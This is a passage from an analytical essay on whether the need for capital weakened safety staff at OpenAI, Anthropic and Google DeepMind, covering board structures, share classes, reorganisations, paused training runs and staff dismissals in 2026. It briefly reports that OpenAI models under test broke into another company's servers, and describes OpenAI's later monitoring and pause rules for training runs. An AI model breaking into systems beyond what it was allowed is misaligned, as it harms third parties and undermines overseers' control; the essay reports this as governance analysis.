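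The committee's weakness is that it consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. When Taylor testified in May, he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

A lack of money can't easily explain this. Under the California agreement, the company must supply, without charge, the staff and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. NASA's safety staff depended on the Shuttle programme for their budget, but OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, which can set its own budget. Either the nonprofit has not asked for such staff, or it has them and has not told the public.

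### The critics' assessment of September 2026

Not For Private Gain assessed each of the 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had kept five, including the nonprofit's power over directors and the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mainly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain. It could not yet judge the other two because their deadlines were in late October.

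The three potential breaches concern the mission-only rule, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of the company's directors. The evidence on the mission-only rule is indirect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's servers, and Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented this. That may be right, but careless testing wouldn't show that directors put shareholders first, or even that decisions about the testing reached them.

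The complaint about independence is better documented. Altman was the only manager on the board, but six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a large business that buys from OpenAI. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

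Another criticism is that OpenAI would face less legal risk for breaking the promises in its Preparedness Framework than for breaking its newer safety rules. It published the newer rules, called the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each breach of them, an amount the company earned in about 13 minutes in the third quarter. The Preparedness Framework still applies, but the new rules are narrower. They leave out its promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and they say OpenAI "may" consult outside testers, where the older framework commits it to working with them.

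The attorneys general may be monitoring OpenAI more closely than the public can see. Its executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and Aguilar and Bracy report that his office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company.

### Safety teams move under research

The restructuring left OpenAI's managers to decide how to organise its safety staff, and they changed the arrangement several times in 2026. In February OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then resigned in July, Gizmodo reported. Neither the team's closure nor Achiam's new title shows that he had lost an argument.

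The July reorganisation affected many more people. Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, then told staff that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, reporting to Glaese, according to WIRED.

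Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke left after the change, though not necessarily because of it. The committee's veto stayed the same.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. CTech, which repeated the report, linked the change to a wave of executive departures and preparations for an IPO. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

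Both accounts agree that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had the whole picture. The two accounts disagree partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI's description is fair if the specialists still meet, pool their findings and give Jain a joint judgement. The Financial Times's description is more accurate if each specialist works mainly for a different research group, even though the number of people hasn't changed.

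Constantin also wrote that the company described the change as streamlining before an IPO. If it did, that would be one of the few direct links between OpenAI's search for capital and the position of its safety staff. But streamlining could mean cutting costs, shortening the chain of command or having fewer teams to describe in a prospectus, and only cutting costs would amount to choosing money over safety work.

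### The training runs that OpenAI paused

OpenAI also acted in a way the hypothesis would not predict. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, roughly, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

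Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

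OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned, and its main American rival, Anthropic, did not pause with it. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The slowdown of Astra may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Caution therefore prevailed even though it was expensive, and such cases test the hypothesis best.

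It is less clear that safety staff overcame any opposition. OpenAI did not say who had asked for the pause or whether anyone had opposed it. The July break-in was already public, and another could have frightened customers, investors and the government, so commercial leaders had their own reasons to agree. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models throughout the pause. According to OpenAI, the committee received regular briefings on the new controls, but these do not show that it made any decisions.

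Not For Private Gain also objects to the order of events. OpenAI had intended to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, but it restarted the large run and announced that it would release Astra "soon" before making that update. It was therefore still deciding what a critical model required while it was building one. The pause was real, but OpenAI largely decided for itself when it had lasted long enough.

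### Christiano's appointment and the postponed IPO

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the Safety and Security Committee. He is an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. In March 2024, after the board dispute, none of OpenAI's directors had made a career in AI safety.

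In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

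Christiano probably strengthens the committee. He can tell when test results leave out something important, which a director from banking or health care might miss. Executives also have a reason to take his objections seriously, because many researchers would believe him if he resigned and said the committee had no real power. But he is one part-time member, and he depends on what the company's staff find and report.

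His appointment may also help OpenAI keep a promise to have, by 28 October 2026, a second director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The wording given to Delaware would allow a newcomer, but the California version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

Four days after Christiano's announcement, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that Altman had ruled out going public that year. On its face, the decision put safety ahead of money, since an IPO would have been the largest single source of new capital open to OpenAI, which has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO in November.

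The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, so Altman ruled out only the early end of that range. OpenAI could still raise money privately, and reportedly did so in November. By the third quarter its revenue was also falling short of its projections, which made it a poor time to sell shares. Safety may have been Altman's true reason for waiting, but he could have given the same reason if his motives were purely financial.

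Public shareholders expect quarterly results, so a company that foresees having to pause training again might prefer to wait before taking them on. If Altman meant what he said, he was protecting the lab's freedom to be cautious by postponing the money from a public listing. That freedom would then have depended on his judgement, since no safety body is publicly known to have required the delay.

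### Three dismissals and a resignation

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had been involved in investigating the July incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

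The researchers denied misconduct in an open letter on 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

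Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the testing group OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He said "talking to METR" was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

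OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company did not specify what the researchers had shared.

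Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely believing they are doing their job, particularly if that job is to keep outside investigators informed. Settling the matter would require seeing the messages, the policy and what managers had authorised. METR could help by saying what it received and whether it had expected to.

The dismissals affect other staff in much the same way whoever is right. Anyone at OpenAI who works with outside testers now knows that a misjudged message can get them dismissed, and unless the company explains what they may share, the safest course is to share less. Outside testers would then learn less, and OpenAI's own committee has no known staff to investigate for itself. Even if the dismissals were justified, staff have lost freedom to speak, which is one of the signs of internal power set out earlier.

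The connection with capital needs is weak. No launch or large sum was visibly at stake, and companies with little need for money also dismiss people for leaking. Embarrassing disclosures could have hurt a future share sale, but nobody has produced evidence that this risk influenced the decision.

David Robinson's resignation became public in the same week. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

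OpenAI uses an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, and he thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), OpenAI responded that it continued to improve its safety measures.

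Robinson's complaint describes a general pattern, so it is weaker evidence of lost power than a specific dispute that other people confirm. But his opponents agree that OpenAI has sped up. In July Chen had told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly". Robinson and his opponents disagree about whether safety work can keep up. Capital needs may explain the faster pace, but competition would produce it too, and OpenAI's leaders may sincerely believe that releasing models gradually is the safest way to learn about them.

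### Whether safety staff gain by joining research

Chen presented the faster pace as a reason for the July merger, and there is a good case for the merger. A separate team that tests finished models has the least time when releases are most frequent, and by the time it tests a model, commercial leaders may have promised customers a release date. Researchers who work on training can act months earlier, when changes are easy and nobody has announced a release. Glaese was also head of alignment before the merger, so on paper OpenAI gave an alignment researcher authority over more of the company rather than putting the safety staff under someone from sales.

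Some later changes fit this view. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it lets ordinary staff stop work faster than the board's committee could.

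The monitoring also uses compute, equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it covers. OpenAI promised Superalignment a share of a different total, but the amount of compute used for monitoring grows with the monitored work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, whereas Superalignment had reportedly received the oldest hardware.

The July incident is a simpler explanation for most of this. OpenAI introduced the controls after its models had broken into another company, and it might have introduced them even with a separate safety department. The merger and the incident came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

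The merger's main risk is that Glaese is now responsible for both the progress of research and its safety. Glaese would have to choose between two of her own goals if a safety researcher wanted to stop a training run that her other teams needed, and the disagreement might never reach anyone else. The Columbia investigators objected to a similar arrangement at NASA. But the merger could help in a dispute with the product teams over a launch, because a vice president who also leads research has more influence than a head of testing would.

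OpenAI has promised to publish more about its monitoring system. The most useful figures would be how often staff have paused a run, how long the pauses lasted, and how often a senior manager restarted the work against staff advice.

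## Anthropic, 2021 to 2026: large sums raised, few votes given to investors

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after its largest investor had obtained a veto over mergers. In 2021 they set up their own lab as a public benefit corporation, which later raised more outside money than almost any company before it. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, outside investors had less formal power over the founders than they did that summer. This suggests that large capital needs do not always lead safety-minded leaders to lose control.

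### Who holds which votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of stock. Three carry votes but no share of the profits, so their holders can have power over the company without investing in it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
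| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. The Class F share alone gives the founders a majority in this vote, and their own Class A shares add to it.

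The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can direct the whole 50.1%, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no majority agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public investors therefore decide the general vote only when the founders have no majority.

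The founders own much less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own fund for public benefit. That implies a total of roughly

846.8 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ 16.9 billion shares,

of which the founders have

(7 × 240 million) ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 10%.

They have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

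In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had these extra votes before and wanted protection from outside shareholders. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

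Before the IPO, investors with voting preferred shares could elect one of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous loops (2026). After the IPO, Class A and Class F shareholders elect that director together, so the founders can choose who it is. Investors therefore lost the only board seat they could fill without the founders, just as the company was about to raise a record sum. They probably had some other rights under an agreement that Anthropic hadn't published.

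### What the Trust can do

The Trust's job is to keep Anthropic to its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their successors. In October 2026 the Trust had one empty seat and four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

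None of the four has made a career in AI safety. Christiano, the alignment researcher who later joined OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The Trust can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), though it seems able to do so only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the prospectus gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust therefore has to work mainly through the directors it picks. Anthropic must warn the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives those directors time to object.

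The Trust was without its board majority for much of 2026. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so Dario Amodei and the other two shareholder-chosen directors could have outvoted the Trust's three. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat, but they may have seen no urgency because there was no conflict.

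It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's agreement with California names a committee that can halt a release. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus has no equally clear rule. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed for the article, had seen no explicit requirement that the board make this decision.

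Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that its members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be good at asking hard questions, but they depend on Anthropic's staff for the answers, as OpenAI's committee depends on OpenAI's staff.

Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees. Daniela Amodei, a founder who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules would normally reserve that committee for independent members, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust, which is meant to watch the founders, has enough power over the board to make Anthropic a "controlled company".

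### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust, but only together with the employees. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on specified protections, so changes to the Trust's powers are presumably among the matters those protections cover.

In 2023, Anthropic had described a different override, which would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might come to own much of the stock needed for that majority. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would give them no such influence over the override that belongs to founders and employees.

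The employees could therefore decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust. OpenAI's employees decided a similar dispute in November 2023, though they had no legal right to, when 97% of them backed the chief executive against the board. They had a share sale at stake, and Anthropic's employees also own a lot of stock. Trustees who wanted to slow the company at great cost would have to persuade employees whose savings depended on its share price.

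But many people joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety, and they could refuse to help founders who wanted to weaken the Trust for commercial reasons. The strength of this check depends largely on whom the company has hired since. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by September 2026, most of them recruited in the previous two years, so the early staff who chose a small safety-focused lab are a minority.

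The arrangement will change if enough founders leave. Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. Directors would then begin serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election at a time, so future shareholders would find it hard to replace the board quickly.

### Why investors agreed

In terms of Aghion and Bolton's model, investors expected such high returns that the founders could raise the money they needed without giving up control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors put in $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. That bought them about 6.7% of the company. Four months later, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' extra votes.

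Investors often accept this kind of bargain. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That doesn't mean founder control causes high returns, because founders of very promising companies may be the only ones who can insist on it.

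Public benefit status gives Anthropic's directors some legal protection when they refuse money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Twitter's directors could hardly have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given that concern more weight, but wouldn't have had to. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

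Investors without votes can still sell their shares, and a falling price would reduce the value of the stock that Anthropic pays its employees while rivals are trying to hire them. Public investors therefore have some influence through the researchers, despite having almost no voting power. But a falling price wouldn't remove the founders, and Anthropic has enough cash to go without new money for some time.

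### Suppliers without votes

The companies that sell Anthropic its compute are also among its biggest investors. By June 2026, Google's stake was worth roughly $135 billion, about 14% of the company and more than all the founders' shares combined. Nolan (2026) reported that in April Google had promised to invest up to $40 billion more, with $30 billion of that dependent on milestones. Microsoft had committed $5 billion and the chip maker Nvidia $10 billion.

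Conditions on future money can give an investor influence much as a vote would. If one of Google's milestones were a revenue target, a launch delayed for safety reasons could postpone a payment of several billion dollars, and the finance chief would know this when the testers asked for more time. If the milestones are about building data centres, a late launch would matter much less.

A supplier also has power when chips are scarce, because it could deliver late or give spare capacity to its own teams or a rival lab. Google builds models that compete with Claude. Google and Amazon also sell Claude to their cloud customers, so losing either company would reduce Anthropic's sales as well as its supply of machines. Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure came to $417 billion by October, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

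Resource dependence theory suggests why this hasn't given any one supplier control. Anthropic buys from several competing companies, whereas OpenAI in 2019 had a single cloud provider that had also supplied 85% of its new capital. A supplier that withheld chips from Anthropic would hurt its own investment and lose one of the largest customers in the industry. Still, moving work to another supplier takes time, and data centres take more than a month to build. In a sudden shortage, Anthropic might be unable to replace a supplier within a quarter, even if it could do so over three years.

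No supplier is publicly known to have used this power to overrule a safety decision at Anthropic. Such pressure would probably be private, and suppliers might never need to state it, because a company that expects to need more chips next year has a reason to avoid annoying its suppliers.

### The memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message from Amodei telling employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. A year earlier the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. Amodei admitted that the new plan would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

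He argued that the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this capital Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He wanted purely financial investment and still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government could use or seize the machines.

Amodei also wrote that investors who might join future rounds could gain soft power over the company, even without votes, and that the largest sums might be hard to raise without agreeing to other things. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and to refuse if investors asked for them. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion round that September, and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, joined a $30 billion round in February 2026.

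Anthropic's need for capital changed whose money it would take. The evidence for this is unusually direct, because Amodei said so himself. The change didn't give the new investors control. Amodei reversed his own earlier position, and there is no public record of safety staff fighting the decision and losing.

In July 2025, Anthropic's most recent valuation was about $61.5 billion, a fifteenth of what it would be in May 2026, and Amodei couldn't have known how easy fundraising would become. By October 2026 the company had so much cash that the Gulf money looks less necessary in hindsight.

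### The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's statement that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the lab's models gained power faster than it could make them safe. A longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses among the sirens.

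In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are mostly in the second group. Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also said it would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

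| | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the lab would hold back | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | When it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Does it depend on rivals? | No | Yes |
| Main check | A commitment made in advance | Published plans and risk reports |

Kaplan, the founder who oversees the policy, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It had also hoped governments would make such commitments binding on everyone, but they hadn't.

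The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023. Since then, Anthropic might have come closer to having to keep its promise, and keeping it would cost more. A pause would have cost little when Anthropic was a $4 billion company with few customers. By February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion, a valuation that depended on models it hadn't trained yet.

Lack of cash is still a poor explanation, because Anthropic announced its $30 billion round less than two weeks before the new policy. A lab with that much money and several strong rivals helps to separate the effect of capital needs from that of competition, and here competition fits better. The two aren't independent, since investors would have paid less for a lab that had fallen behind.

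Those who wanted to keep going prevailed over those who wanted a binding rule. Some safety staff doubted that the old rule was workable, so it is hard to say how many were on the losing side. But the change weakened the position of safety staff. Under the 2023 wording, a tester who found the safeguards inadequate could point to a promise that colleagues who wanted to continue had to address. The tester may now also have to convince leaders that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI and Google, which is not a safety question, because of the 2026 wording.

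Anthropic has since taken the same position on slowing AI development more generally. "Pacing the Frontier" is a set of proposals for doing so. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as accepting one of them, outside evaluators inside the company, but putting off the rest until the whole industry agrees.

### The Pentagon's terms

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, rejected the Pentagon's demand to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Amodei said the company could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's terms.

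The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which earned that much in about 26 hours at its 2026 third-quarter rate. The threatened punishment was much larger. After Amodei refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, a label that could also make military contractors drop the company. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a court that the government's actions might cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

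Rao had a reason to give a high estimate, since Anthropic was suing. The losses also turned out smaller than they might have been. Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days, and in August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Between those two events, investors more than doubled Anthropic's valuation.

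But Amodei knew none of this when he refused. He risked a large amount of revenue to keep two restrictions, even though his company needed money. A board full of investors' representatives might have told him to settle.

This dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not about a test result or a request for more time, and there is no sign that safety staff had to overcome opposition inside the company. It shows that the founders could refuse money, but it is weaker evidence of whether the testers could make them refuse it.

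Anthropic has also held back products. In 2022 it had a version of Claude ready before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but didn't release it, partly to avoid speeding up a race. In 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the compute for research and safety. That choice could equally be good business, because companies pay more for coding tools than for pictures. The 2022 decision probably hurt Anthropic the most, because it let OpenAI release the first mass-market chatbot. At the time, Anthropic had little money and few investors to answer to.

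### Resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before the company published its new scaling policy. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt such pressure, but he didn't describe a decision he opposed or say whether the pressure came from investors, competitors or the pace of work. He may have known that the policy was about to change, but he didn't give that as a reason. Jay Kreps's departure from the board in May is even weaker evidence, because he runs a software company and presumably left over a conflict of interest.

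### Did the founders keep power or change their minds?

The optimistic reading is that people who cared about safety before they had money have kept control of a very expensive lab. The share structure strongly supports this reading, since investors provided well over $100 billion but cannot elect a single director against the founders' wishes. The claim that needing capital gives investors power therefore fails at Anthropic, at least as far as formal rights go.

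The other reading is that investors didn't need votes because the founders came to think like fundraisers. In 2019 Amodei's most important demand at OpenAI was to protect a promise to stop competing with a safer rival. In 2026 his own company decided that stopping while others continued would do no good. The Gulf memo shows a similar change, openly attributed to the need for money. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, although a document written by lawyers for investors is a poor guide to what anyone believes.

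Some of the apparent change may be consistent with what the founders always thought. Anthropic has argued since its early years that it must build frontier models to study and influence them. Someone who believes that will accept more compromises as the frontier becomes more expensive, even if their values stay the same. In addition, the promise Amodei defended in 2019 applied to a rival that shared OpenAI's concern for safety, and he may not think Anthropic has one.

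The Pentagon case is the hardest to fit into the second reading, since leaders who had come to think only as fundraisers would have taken the deal. Both decisions in February 2026 make sense if the founders will give up revenue but not their place at the frontier. Refusing the Pentagon put sales at risk but left Anthropic free to train its next model. A pause in training would have threatened its place at the frontier, which the founders believe makes the rest of their work possible.

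This leaves safety staff in a weaker position than the share structure suggests. They can probably win when caution means losing a customer or restricting a product, but when it means falling behind, they have to persuade seven founders who have said publicly that falling behind alone is a mistake. Neither the Trust nor the board has yet publicly shown that it would oppose the founders on this.

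## Google DeepMind and Meta: labs paid for by a parent company

The founders of DeepMind, a London lab started in 2010, sold the whole company to Google in 2014, whereas Anthropic's founders raised outside money on terms that kept them in control. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports that Hassabis already knew the AI race would depend on who could afford to keep going. Since the sale, nobody at the lab has had to persuade outside investors to pay for a training run. The same is true of Meta's AI researchers. If safety staff lose power at these labs too, the need to raise outside money can't be the whole explanation.

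Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion on capital projects in 2026 to support its AI work, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would cover about

122 ÷ 205 × 12 ≈ 7 months

of that.

Outside shareholders also have little formal power over either parent. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. But compute is still scarce inside both companies, and whoever allocates it also has the parent's other businesses to protect.

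### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics and safety board to oversee their technology after the sale to Google. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, was the most eager to press for it, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography. The founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported that they didn't think a single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

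DeepMind's proposals to Google included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofits use (Singh 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be Google executives.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. According to its accounts, the lab lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet forgave about £1.1 billion of its debt. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone to cover such losses, and Google had little reason to keep doing so for a lab it no longer controlled. The founders couldn't afford to buy back control, like the founders in Aghion and Bolton's model who give it up for good.

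This supports the idea that founders lose power when they need capital, but it doesn't show that power shifts as costs rise. Google has owned DeepMind since the sale, when the lab was small and fairly cheap to run. Most companies would also refuse to give up a valuable subsidiary, whatever its costs. The lab's leaders were the ones who lost, though what they wanted was partly a safety measure.

### The merger with Google Brain

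OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. Fortune (2023) reported that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI lab, in April 2023 to avoid falling behind. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, moved out of management.

Google announced that the merger would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". At about that time, Hassabis told Mallaby more bluntly, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on Google's lawn.

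The merger gave a research leader authority over more people, so it doesn't fit the claim that executives gain power at researchers' expense. But the researchers' work changed as the lab moved from research towards products. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees and reported in June 2024 that this move had frustrated staff, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

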